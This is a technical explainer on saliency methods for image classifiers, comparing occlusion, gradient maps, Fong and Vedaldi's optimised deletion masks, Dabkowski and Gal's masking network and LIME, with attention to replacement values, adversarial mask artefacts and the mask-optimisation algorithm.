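# Learned Masks and Surrogate Models for Explaining Classifiers: Fong and Vedaldi, Dabkowski and Gal, and LIME

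## What these methods do and how they differ from occlusion

Learned masks and surrogate models explain a single prediction of a trained classifier, usually an image classifier. These methods fit a mask or a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour and use it as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates the classifier near one input with a simple linear model. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched each image for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier's score drop sharply. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a neural network to mark the relevant region of any image in a single step. All three are alternatives to occlusion, an older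 method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

### The attribution problem

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture x and returns a score f_c(x) for each class c, usually a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 for "polar bear" does not show which part of the picture produced it. Dabkowski and Gal raise the standard worry that, if polar bears are the only class in the data that appears with snow, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A test set from the same source will not expose the problem, because its bears appear in snow too.

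The attribution problem is to give every input feature (here, every pixel) a number measuring how much it contributed to the classifier's score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a classifier and an input with d features and returns d importance scores. They point out that the problem as stated has no unique solution, because one prediction is not enough to determine d scores. Every method therefore has to add its own definition of "contributed", and two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either containing a mistake.

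A few terms recur throughout. A saliency map is a picture of the importance scores, with one value per pixel, which software usually draws as a heat map over the image. A perturbation is any deliberate change to the input. A mask, m, is an array of values from 0 to 1 laid over the image, where 1 means that a pixel stays as it is and 0 means that something else takes its place. If a is the replacement image, the masked image is

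m · x + (1 − m) · a,

computed pixel by pixel. A pixel of brightness 200, with a replacement value of 100 and a mask value of 0.25, comes out at 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 100 = 125. The replacement might be grey, noise or a blurred copy of the image, and the choice affects the result.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings. Their test needs nothing beyond the ability to run the classifier:

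1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the score for the class of interest.
2. Cover one square patch with plain grey, run the classifier again and note the new score.
3. Move the square by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
4. Subtract each new score from the original one, and write the drop onto the pixels that the square covered.

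The result is a saliency map in which large values mark the patches that the score depends on. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the class probability at each position of the square, so important places have low values in their pictures. Later authors use the subtraction instead. The formula in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) spreads each drop evenly over the patch and sums the contributions from all positions.

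In one of their examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the score for "car wheel" depended most on the wheel, although the strongest feature deep inside the network responded to lettering on the bodywork. In a third picture, of several people and an Afghan hound, the strongest internal feature responded to the human faces, while the class score depended on the dog. The last two cases are a good argument for testing the output directly, since the most active internal feature would have pointed to the wrong part of the picture.

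Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, describe perturbation methods of this kind as directly interpretable, because each value on the map corresponds to an actual change in the image and an actual change in the output. They also point out that the user has to fix the size of the square in advance, without knowing how large the important features are. A small square may hide part of a face but leave enough visible to support the score, while a large one blurs the face together with everything around it. Trying several sizes multiplies the work.

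Occlusion takes many runs of the classifier, one for each position of the square. For an image 224 pixels on a side (the input size that Zeiler and Fergus used), a 32-pixel square moving in steps of 8 pixels has 25 positions along each side, so one map takes 625 runs. With steps of a single pixel, it takes 37,249. In the course notes *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) says that occlusion usually takes hundreds of runs per image and that a square is an arbitrary shape.

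Occlusion also removes only one patch at a time, so it can't show which regions matter jointly. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the full "dog" score, covering one at a time doesn't lower the score. The map comes out blank, although the dogs are the whole reason for the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi cite this restriction to fixed regions as a reason for their own approach, which can weigh the joint effect of several regions. Testing every combination of patches would also work in principle, but an image cut into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, has about 563 trillion combinations. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) samples combinations at random instead. Another option is to use gradients to search for a good combination.

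### The plain gradient map

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. Each slope is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a neural network, backpropagation (the procedure used in training) computes all of these slopes in a single backward pass, whereas occlusion needs hundreds of forward runs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made a saliency map by computing the slopes at a given image, dropping their signs, and, for colour images, keeping the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel.

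Their justification starts from a linear classifier, f(x) = w · x + b, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. They argued that the size of each weight in such a classifier gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function.

Fong and Vedaldi object to this starting point (Vedaldi is a co-author of both papers). The gradient of a linear classifier is w for every image, so it gives every image the same explanation. For example, a classifier of two-pixel images with the score 2x₁ + x₂ gives (0, 5) a score of 5, all from the second pixel, and (3, 0) a score of 6, all from the first. The gradient is (2, 1) in both cases, so for (0, 5) it ranks the first pixel above the second, even though the first is black and contributes nothing.

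The weights show which pixel would change the score most if it were altered slightly, but not which pixels produced the score that the classifier gave. Fong and Vedaldi trace the confusion to the kind of change under study. The gradient covers arbitrary small changes to the image, whereas saliency concerns the deletion of parts of it. They therefore represent deletion as multiplying the image x by a mask m, and study f(m · x). Its slope with respect to the mask, taken where nothing is yet deleted, is the gradient multiplied by the image. For the two-pixel classifier, this gives (0, 5) for the first image and (6, 0) for the second, which correctly divides the score in both cases. These values are also exactly the drops in score that occlusion would record on setting one pixel at a time to zero.

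This agreement does not hold for a deep network, because the gradient describes only the effect of an infinitesimal deletion. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes the problem as saturation, in which a unit's output has reached its maximum or minimum, so small changes in the input do not affect it and the gradient is zero. In the photograph with two dogs, suppose each dog supplies one unit of evidence and the score is the smaller of 1 and the total. Dimming either dog slightly does not change the score, so the gradient map is blank, like the occlusion map, even though deleting both dogs lowers the score from 1 to 0. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, says more generally that gradient methods are faster than occlusion but do not always reflect real changes in the output.

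Fong and Vedaldi also suggest that the linear-classifier problem affects neural networks, though less severely, and that it can explain why gradient maps look diffuse, with strong responses in apparently empty parts of the picture. This interpretation is plausible, but they run no experiment to isolate the effect. The case against the linear example does not depend on it.

### A mask, a masking network and a surrogate

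Fong and Vedaldi learn a separate mask for each image. They start with a rough mask and adjust its values by gradient descent to lower the class score as much as possible while deleting as little of the image as possible. In their standard setting, the mask is a 28 × 28 grid (784 values) and is adjusted over 300 steps. The deleted region doesn't have to be a square or lie in a single place, so one mask can cover two separate dogs.

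Dabkowski and Gal train a second neural network, called a masking network, in advance. It takes an image and the name of a class and outputs a mask. They train it on 250,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping the classifier fixed and using it to judge how good each mask is. The trained network can then produce masks for more than a hundred new images a second. Each classifier needs its own masking network, so they trained three for three ImageNet classifiers.

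LIME explains a classifier's prediction by fitting a surrogate model instead of optimising a mask. Ribeiro and colleagues divide the image into superpixels, patches of adjoining similar pixels, and grey out random selections of them. They record the classifier's score for each altered image, then fit the surrogate, a linear model with one weight per superpixel, to predict the score from which superpixels remain. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The superpixels with the largest positive weights form the explanation. The 2016 implementation took around 10 minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a large image network from Google.

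### Where the label "gradient-based secondary model" fits

Only the masking network both uses the classifier's gradients and builds a second model, although the label "gradient-based secondary-model methods" is sometimes applied to all of this work. LIME builds a second model, the surrogate, but never uses the classifier's gradients. Fong and Vedaldi use gradients at every step but train no second network. They call explanations "meta-predictors", meaning rules that predict how the classifier will respond. A mask is a small model only in that loose sense, because it is an array of numbers and cannot take a new image as input.

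The surveys divide the field differently. Wang and colleagues list perturbation, surrogate, decomposition and gradient methods as separate branches, with LIME under surrogates, while the chapter *Saliency Maps* has only two types and puts LIME with the perturbation methods. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) group 26 methods together, including occlusion, LIME, RISE and both kinds of mask, as ways of simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model output they examine and how they summarise the effect.

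The distinction matters because some criticisms apply only to methods that train a second model. Cooper and colleagues complain that explanations from a trained saliency network are "fundamentally divorced from the model in question". Fong and Vedaldi optimise their mask directly on the classifier, so this doesn't apply to their method. The criticism seems too strong even for a masking network, since anyone who can run the classifier can apply the network's mask to the image and check how the score changes. But Cooper and colleagues do identify an extra source of error, because the network may have learned biases of its own.

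### Access to the classifier

In practice, the methods differ in what they require from the classifier. The run counts below are typical or published settings. The LIME count comes from Fong and Vedaldi, and the RISE count is the number of masks Cooper and colleagues report for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

| Method | Gradients of the classifier | Work for one new image |
|---|---|---|
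| Plain gradient map | Needed for every explanation | One forward and one backward pass |
| Optimised mask | Needed for every explanation | 300 steps, each with a backward pass |
| Masking network | Needed only in training | One forward pass of the masking network |
| LIME | Not needed | About 5,000 runs of the classifier |
| Occlusion | Not needed | Hundreds of runs or more |
| RISE | Not needed | 8,000 runs |

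Both mask papers have "black box" in their titles, but strictly speaking neither method treats the classifier as one. Fong and Vedaldi write that their method extracts information from the black box "by computing its gradient", and Dabkowski and Gal present a technique for "any differentiable image classifier". They use the term to mean that the user need not know how the network's layers fit together or modify any of them. Petsiuk and colleagues reserve it for a model known only through its inputs and outputs, so they count the optimised mask among the methods that need access to the classifier's internals.

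If a company offers a classifier over the internet and returns only class probabilities, an outsider can run occlusion, LIME or RISE on it but cannot optimise a mask by backpropagation. The output of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to optimise a mask either. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain predictions of a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Training the masking network requires the classifier's gradients, but a user who receives the finished network can produce masks without access to the classifier.

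## What replaces the removed part of the input

Occlusion, LIME and learned masks all compare an image with a version of it that lacks some part. Most image classifiers, however, cannot accept an image with missing pixels. The usual kind, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the image and needs a value at every pixel. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that anyone who removes a region must therefore fill it with other pixel values, and that none of the usual choices has a clear justification.

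As before, a mask m mixes the original image x with a replacement image, here called A, to give the edited image

E = x · m + A · (1 − m),

so m = 1 keeps a pixel and m = 0 removes it. A drop in the score measures the effect of exchanging x for A in that region, so every importance value depends on A as well as on x.

The two-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ + x₂ gives the image (3, 4) a score of 10. Replacing one pixel at a time with 0 lowers the score by 6 for the first pixel and 4 for the second, so the first seems to matter more. Replacing each with 3 instead lowers it by 0 and 1, so the second seems to matter more. Both calculations are correct, but the ranking depends on the replacement value. A region that already matches its replacement always gets zero importance, so black fill can never show that a black object matters.

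Trained networks show the same dependence. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then replaced 782 of the 784 pixels in each test image. Accuracy was 99.5% when they filled those pixels with the dataset's average value, but 78.7% when they used the lowest value in the image.

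### Constant colours, noise and introduced evidence

The simplest replacement is a single colour, usually black or grey. Jain and colleagues trace the popularity of black to a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. They regard the choice as arbitrary when the model has bias terms, as most networks do, or when only part of the image is black. Zero can also mean mid-grey rather than black, because many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before running the classifier.

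No replacement colour is neutral for every class. Dabkowski and Gal use the term "introduced evidence" for information that the replacement itself supplies. If part of a picture is painted flat green, the classifier may respond as it would to grass, which may raise the scores of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. An occlusion map would then show the covered part as evidence against "giraffe", whatever it contained. A flat patch also has an outline, so a patch that exactly covers a bird leaves the bird's silhouette in the picture.

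Filling the removed region with noise avoids using a single colour that could itself influence the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi consider drawing a separate random value for each pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Dabkowski and Gal combine noise with a random background colour. They vary the replacement while training their masking network, reasoning that an unpredictable replacement is harder to exploit. However, noise has its own texture, and ordinary photographs rarely contain regions of pure noise.

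### Blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with nearer pixels weighted more heavily. The width of the Gaussian, σ, sets the strength of the blur, and both mask papers use σ = 10 pixels. Blurring keeps the general colours of the scene and creates no sharp contrasts, so it gives the classifier less new evidence than a flat patch does.

Blur also removes less. Dabkowski and Gal warn that it works poorly on images with low spatial frequencies, where colour and brightness change gradually, such as a seashore or mountains. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of a regular wave pattern that repeats every L pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/L²). At σ = 10, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 0.7% of its contrast, so fur and lettering disappear, while one that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 82%. The broad bands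 of sand, sea and sky that make up most of a seashore image therefore remain visible after blurring.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested the extreme case by blurring entire photographs. The probability of the target class after blurring, averaged over 2,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, was 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When an image's score stays this high after total blurring, enlarging the mask may not bring it near zero, and the resulting map may cover the whole picture.

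The blur formula printed in Fong and Vedaldi's paper reverses the mask by mistake. The paper's constant and noise formulas keep a pixel where m = 1, and its objective penalises every departure from 1. But the blur formula sets the blur width to σ₀ · m, which blurs most where m = 1 and not at all where m = 0. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses σ_max · (1 − m), which leaves a pixel unblurred where m = 1.

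Even the corrected version differs from the general formula for E, because it varies the blur width from pixel to pixel, whereas the general formula mixes the sharp image with one fully blurred copy. The results agree where m is 0 or 1 throughout a region, but not at intermediate values. At m = 0.5, a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels keeps half its contrast in the mixture, but less than 1% under a blur of width 5. Software that uses the mixture therefore leaves more fine detail in half-deleted regions.

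### The local mean and generated content

HiPe, an occlusion method by Cooper and colleagues, starts with large squares and subdivides only those that matter most. It fills each square with the average colour of the pixels being removed. This fill did only about 1% better than grey or blur on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the labelled object. Cooper and colleagues describe the best way to perturb an image as an open question.

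Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, object to all fixed recipes because they ignore the rest of the picture. They ask what the classifier would predict if it had not seen the region at all, and define the answer as an average over everything that might plausibly have been there:

p(c | kept part) = average of p(c | kept part, fill) over plausible fills.

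Suppose that eight of ten plausible fills for a hole in a lawn are grass and two contain a dog. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 for each grass fill and 0.90 for each dog fill. The average, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22, is the figure to compare with the original image's score.

Chang and colleagues fill the removed part with a generative model, which learns from many photographs how to complete a damaged one. Their method, FIDO ("fill in the dropout"), learns a probability for every pixel and draws masks from those probabilities. Each mask value is strictly 0 or 1 because the generator needs a definite set of pixels to fill. The researchers compared three simple replacements with three that depend on the surroundings: the average of the remaining pixels in a 15 × 15 window, a variational autoencoder (VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs images), and CA-GAN, a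 stronger generator that uses texture from the rest of the picture.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested replacements more directly. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outline in four ways and ran a classifier that recognised 92.3% of the intact images. Their generator was the same as CA-GAN. The table lists their recognition rates beside the scores Chang and colleagues report for FIDO on 50,000 ImageNet images. Localisation error is the share of images where a box drawn from the map overlaps the true object box too little. The saliency metric is lower for small crops that the classifier still recognises. Lower scores are better on both measures.

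| Replacement | Bird images still recognised | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour or grey | 13.3% | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of surrounding pixels | not tested | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | not tested | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 8.9% | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Blurred birds were about three times as recognisable as birds replaced by generated content. Noise left the fewest recognisable images, but it is not necessarily the best replacement, because a fill can lower recognition by disrupting the classifier as well as by removing evidence. In the FIDO results, CA-GAN had the best score on the saliency metric but the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps highlight a few informative pixels, while people draw boxes around whole objects. This is plausible, but the localisation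 test is also weak, since a fixed box in the centre of every image had an error of 46.9%, almost as low as the best map in the table.

Filling the removed region with generated content makes the explanation depend on the generator. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid a patch of a freight car, the generator plausibly filled in the missing part of the car. A part can therefore receive almost no importance because the remaining parts make it predictable, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

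The choice of objective also matters, because it determines what the generator has to fill in. Chang and colleagues use the preservation objective, which looks for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when everything else is replaced. The generator then has to invent a background from a fragment of the object. Agarwal and Nguyen found that it pasted feathers and beaks into the background of bird pictures, because it had not been trained for this task. They prefer the deletion objective, which looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, so that the generator only has to extend a background over an object. But Chang and colleagues had chosen preservation because deletion gave them more artefacts.

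### Adversarial artefacts

If the mask can take any value at each pixel, gradient descent can lower the class score without hiding the object. It can do this by producing an adversarial artefact, a fine pattern that changes the prediction without removing anything a person would call evidence. Neural networks are sensitive to such patterns because many tiny changes can add up.

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that, for half of them, moving the pixel 2% of the way towards its replacement lowers the log-odds of the class by 0.0004. (The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class.) Together, these changes lower the log-odds by about 10, enough to take a probability of 0.99 below 0.01. A penalty on the total amount deleted does little to prevent this, since 25,088 changes of 2% incur about the same penalty as deleting a square 22 pixels wide.

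Dabkowski and Gal take a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat" and multiply it by an adversarial mask. The classifier no longer recognises the cat, although a person can barely see any change. This mask is useless as a saliency map because it marks no part of the cat as the reason for the prediction.

Fong and Vedaldi give two examples in which they optimise a mask to suppress the five most probable classes of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The first image shows a cup, and they replace the masked region using constant colour, noise and blur together. The optimised mask adds structured swirls along the rim. The second image shows a pole against the sky, and they use only a constant colour. The mask leaves the pole in place and adds sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. The penalties on size and roughness have the same weights in the pole example as in their standard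 setting, which uses blur.

They argue that constant colour and noise are more vulnerable because they allow sharp colour contrasts. The swirls on the cup suggest that including blur is not a complete defence, and Fong and Vedaldi also use jitter, smoothing and low-resolution masks. Chang and colleagues argue that deletion is especially vulnerable because raising any of the other 999 ImageNet classes is enough to lower the score for the target class. Preservation has to keep one particular class high, which is harder to do by accident.

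### Images unlike the training data

The replacement can distort the result even when nobody optimises the mask. A classifier learns from ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to trust its output on a photograph full of grey rectangles, which researchers call "out of distribution". The score may reflect the masking as much as the loss of the object. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, an intact picture of a freight car had a class probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car reduced it to 0.391. Greying out superpixels in the background, with the car still there, reduced it to 0.003.

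Jain and colleagues measured the problem on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, by blacking out patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In a picture of a flatworm, the prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they removed. Across many images, removing half the patches at random shifted the predictions towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze" and "carton". The network often changed its answer even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had masked a quarter of the image, its new predictions had little connection in meaning to the original ones.

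Jain and colleagues tested how the fill colour affects LIME by producing explanations with eight different colours and comparing the highest-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random selections would. When they blacked out the highest-ranked regions, the prediction changed about as quickly as when they blacked out random ones. The usual check therefore cannot be used to distinguish a good explanation from a random one for this network. The LIME rankings may still contain information, because the test also used masking, which could have hidden a real difference.

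Masking can also raise a score. Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the back bumper of a truck, and the probability of the correct class rose from 0.717 to 0.850. In the follow-up paper, Fong and colleagues kept about 15% of a porcupine picture and blurred the rest, and the class score was higher than for the whole image. The score alone doesn't show whether the removed part contained evidence for other classes or the blur introduced evidence for "porcupine".

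Subramanian and colleagues ranked the pixels by the gradient of the error and replaced the lowest-ranked 10% with the dataset average. The average accuracy of their networks for all ten handwritten digits rose from 99.03% to 99.6% across the whole test set. Some amounts of masking also improved performance in detecting singing in audio recordings. The researchers suggest that preserving the edges of the object is the most important factor.

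The signs of the gradients suggest another explanation. Subramanian and colleagues computed the error from the correct label, and their lowest-ranked pixels were those where a higher value would increase it. Replacing such a pixel, when it is bright, with the much darker average pushes the network towards the right answer. Two of their other results fit this explanation. The improvement vanished when they ignored the signs, and filling with the highest value reversed the effect of removing high-ranked and low-ranked pixels. If so, the increase occurred because the replacement supplied some information about the correct label, and it is not evidence that irrelevant pixels had distracted the network.

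### Removing a region inside the network

Retraining a classifier on masked images makes such images more familiar to it, but also produces a different classifier. Some researchers instead leave the pixels alone and change how the existing network processes them. Jain and colleagues do this with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each as a separate token that includes its position. A transformer can process a smaller set of tokens, so they drop the ones for the removed region. Their transformer mostly kept its original prediction when large parts of the image were missing, and its LIME explanations did better than random ones. The method needs no fill colour, but it can't be used to explain a convolutional network.

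Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, developed a counterpart for convolutional networks, called ConvAD. It switches off the activations, or intermediate values, that come from the removed region:

1. Run a layer on the unedited image or on the output of the previous layer.
2. For each position in the layer's output, calculate what fraction of the positions feeding into it are still unmasked.
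3. Set the output to zero wherever this fraction is not above a threshold τ, and update the mask to match.
4. Repeat through the network, with extra checks where a layer changes the size of its output.

If a 3 × 3 filter covers four unmasked positions out of nine, the unmasked fraction is 0.44. The output stays on at τ = 0, the setting in all the experiments, but would go off at τ = 0.5. When nothing is masked, the modified network gives exactly the same output as the original. LayerMask, an earlier method with a similar aim, does not guarantee this.

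Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three convolutional networks, using 150 images from each of three datasets. For each image they looked for a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that the classifier still assigns the original class when all other pixels are removed, but not when any more are removed. They compared ConvAD with LayerMask and with four fixed fill values (the minimum, the maximum, the average and zero). No fixed value was consistently the best. In one example, every fixed value produced a set of pixels that the classifier labelled "ibex" even though the set contained no part of the ibex, while the ConvAD set included part of the animal.

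To measure robustness, they pasted each set of pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes, and counted how often the network still predicted the original class. They report that ConvAD was 30 to 40% more robust on average. Its pixel sets also transferred to other networks up to 22% better. Robustness on photographic backgrounds was still low, at roughly 20% for the sets that met the strictest confidence requirement.

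Differences in size complicate the comparison. At that requirement, ConvAD's sets for ResNet-50 on ImageNet covered 23.8% of the image on average, against 11.0% to 21.8% for the fixed values. For RegNet, another of the networks, the figures were 15.9% against 6.3% to 10.2%. A larger piece of the original picture should survive pasting more often, whatever method selected it, and Chanchal and colleagues discount the high transfer scores of one LayerMask variant for this reason. But ConvAD does more than enlarge the same regions. On the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, its highest overlaps with the fixed-value sets were between 0.2 and 0.47, whereas a set lying wholly inside another twice its size would score 0.67.

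The claim that ConvAD needs no masking value is too strong, because the next layer still receives zeros in place of the removed activations. Information from the hidden region can also leak through filters that overlap its border, especially when the mask consists of many scattered holes. Because the method modifies the network's internal calculations, it cannot explain a classifier that is available only through its inputs and outputs.

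## Optimising a mask for a single image

Fong and Vedaldi derive their search for a small deletion mask from a general definition of an explanation. Under this definition, one can measure how wrong an explanation is.

### Explanations as predictors

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier responds to certain inputs. For a classifier meant to return +1 for pictures of robins and −1 for everything else, one possible rule is that it returns +1 exactly when the picture shows a robin. The rule's error is the share of pictures on which the classifier responds differently than the rule predicts, and a lower error means a more faithful explanation. In this example, the error is the same as the classifier's own error rate, so the rule is of little use to anyone who already knows what the classifier is for.

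A more informative rule is that the classifier gives the same answer for a picture and a rotated copy. One can test this by rotating many pictures and counting how often the answer changes. If it changes for 30 out of 1,000 pairs, the rule's error is 3%.

Because faithfulness is a prediction error, a computer can search for explanations in the way it trains a model. It chooses, from a family of rules Q, the one that minimises

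λ · R(Q) + the average error of Q over a sample of inputs,

where R(Q) is a penalty and λ sets its weight. The penalty favours simple rules, but simplicity isn't enough. "Rotating a picture by 0 degrees does not change the answer" is simple, always true and useless. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also let the penalty reward rules that claim more, such as invariance up to the largest possible angle.

Fong and Vedaldi explain a single prediction with a local rule, which covers only altered versions of one picture. A deletion mask amounts to a rule that the classifier's score will collapse if the region in the mask is blurred. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this. In the paper's opening example, GoogLeNet gives a picture a probability of 0.9973 for "flute", and blurring the region in the mask lowers this to 0.0007. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected the mask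 for its low score on the same picture, which makes this, in machine-learning terms, a result on the training data.

### Deletion and preservation

Write m_u for the mask value at location u and E(m) for the edited image. The deletion objective is to choose the mask that minimises

λ · Σ (1 − m_u) + f_c(E(m)).

The sum measures how much of the picture the mask removes, and the second term is the class score that remains. The preservation objective reverses both parts:

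λ · Σ m_u − f_c(E(m)).

The preservation objective penalises what the mask keeps and rewards a high score. Some papers use a mask value of 1 to mean "removed", so their deletion objective has Σ m_u as its size penalty. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) use this form in *SAM*, a study of how explanations change with a method's settings, and so does *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

The two objectives can give different regions for the same prediction. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, either dog is enough for the full score. A deletion mask has to remove both, while a preservation mask can keep one and blur the other. If a classifier recognises a violinist only when both the violin and the bow are visible, a deletion mask can remove just one of them, but a preservation mask has to keep both.

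Fong and Vedaldi use deletion for nearly all their results. In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, they compare deletion and preservation masks on a set of pictures and judge by eye that the deletion masks are better. They reason that a picture always contains some evidence that a mask can delete, but if the original score is already low, a preservation mask may be unable to raise it without creating artefacts. Chang and colleagues, as described above, preferred preservation. Preservation is still used, for example in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which fits soft masks to find sufficient pixels.

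### The full objective

With only a size penalty, gradient descent tends to find adversarial artefacts. The full objective adds a smoothness penalty and an average over small shifts of the picture:

λ₁ · Σ (1 − m_u) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m_u|^β + average over shifts τ of f_c(E(x shifted by τ; M)).

Here m is a coarse 28 × 28 grid, and M is m enlarged and smoothed to cover the full image. ∇m_u denotes the differences between a cell and its neighbours, each raised to the power β in the sum. The published settings are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, λ₂ = 10⁻² and β = 3.

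Without the first term, which penalises the size of the deleted region, the best mask would often remove the whole picture. If the penalty is a sum over the 784 cells, each deleted cell adds 0.0001 to the objective. Deleting 100 cells then adds 0.01, and deleting all 784 adds only 0.078, while cutting the score from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.8. The penalty therefore hardly discourages deleting an important region, but a cell is worth deleting only if doing so lowers the score by more than 0.0001.

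The second term is the total-variation penalty, which favours smooth masks. At the published weights, it can be far larger than the first term. The table gives both terms for four masks, with total variation computed from the differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours.

| Mask on the 28 × 28 grid | Size cost | Smoothness cost |
|---|---|---|
| A block of 10 × 10 cells with a sharp edge | 0.010 | 0.400 |
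| The same block, fading out in four equal steps | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 100 separate cells, none touching another | 0.010 | 4.000 |
| Every second cell dimmed by 2%, like a chequerboard | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

Cubing the differences penalises a gradual edge much less than a sharp one, since one step of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four steps of 0.25 add 0.0625 in total. The masks therefore look like soft blobs. One hundred scattered deletions add 4, more than any fall in a probability could offset. But cubing also barely penalises faint patterns, which were the danger in the earlier example of an adversarial artefact. With an exponent of 1, the penalty for the chequerboard would be 0.30 instead of 0.0001.

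The coarse grid and smoothing protect against faint patterns, which the cubic penalty does not. The optimiser adjusts 784 numbers instead of 50,176, and each covers a square of 8 × 8 pixels. After enlarging the grid, Fong and Vedaldi blur it with a Gaussian 5 pixels wide, which removes about 97% of the contrast of a chequerboard of alternate cells.

The third term is the average score when the picture moves by a few pixels and the mask stays where it is. Fong and Vedaldi call this jitter. A mask that covers a cup still covers it after a shift of 3 pixels, but a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the cup's rim may stop working. They justify jitter by their general definition of an explanation as a predictor, which should generalise and so should not depend on the fine details of one mask. The shifted pictures are the sample of inputs over which the method averages the error, although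 they are nearly identical.

*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) tested the smoothness penalty by leaving it out. Its method, I-GOS, uses nearly the same objective with a different search direction. The deletion score is the area under the class-probability curve as pixels are removed in order of importance (lower is better), and the insertion score is the same area as pixels are restored to a blurred picture (higher is better). On 224 × 224 masks, leaving out the penalty improved the deletion score slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but lowered the insertion score from 0.525 to 0.371. The masks still destroyed the prediction, but the regions they marked contained less of the evidence for it, as one would expect of adversarial artefacts. On 28 × 28 masks the insertion score fell only from 0.570 to 0.518, which suggests that a coarse grid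 partly substitutes for the penalty.

### The algorithm

For a 224 × 224 picture and GoogLeNet, the standard procedure has the following steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact picture and on a fully blurred copy (σ = 10 pixels), and note the target class's probability for each.
2. Blur a circle in the centre of the picture. Increase its radius from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5, and stop at the first circle that takes the score 99% of the way from the intact value to the fully blurred value. If the two values are 0.95 and 0.05, the score has to reach 0.059. If no circle is enough, start with the whole picture blurred.
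3. Soften the edge of the circle with a Gaussian blur of 10 pixels and shrink the result to 28 × 28 cells. This is the starting mask.
4. Enlarge the mask by a factor of 8 and smooth it with a Gaussian blur of 5 pixels.
5. Draw a random shift of 0 to 3 pixels and apply it.
6. Blur the picture according to the mask, run the classifier and read off the probability of the target class.
7. Add the size and smoothness penalties, and use backpropagation to compute the slope of the total with respect to each of the 784 mask values.
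8. Update the values with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
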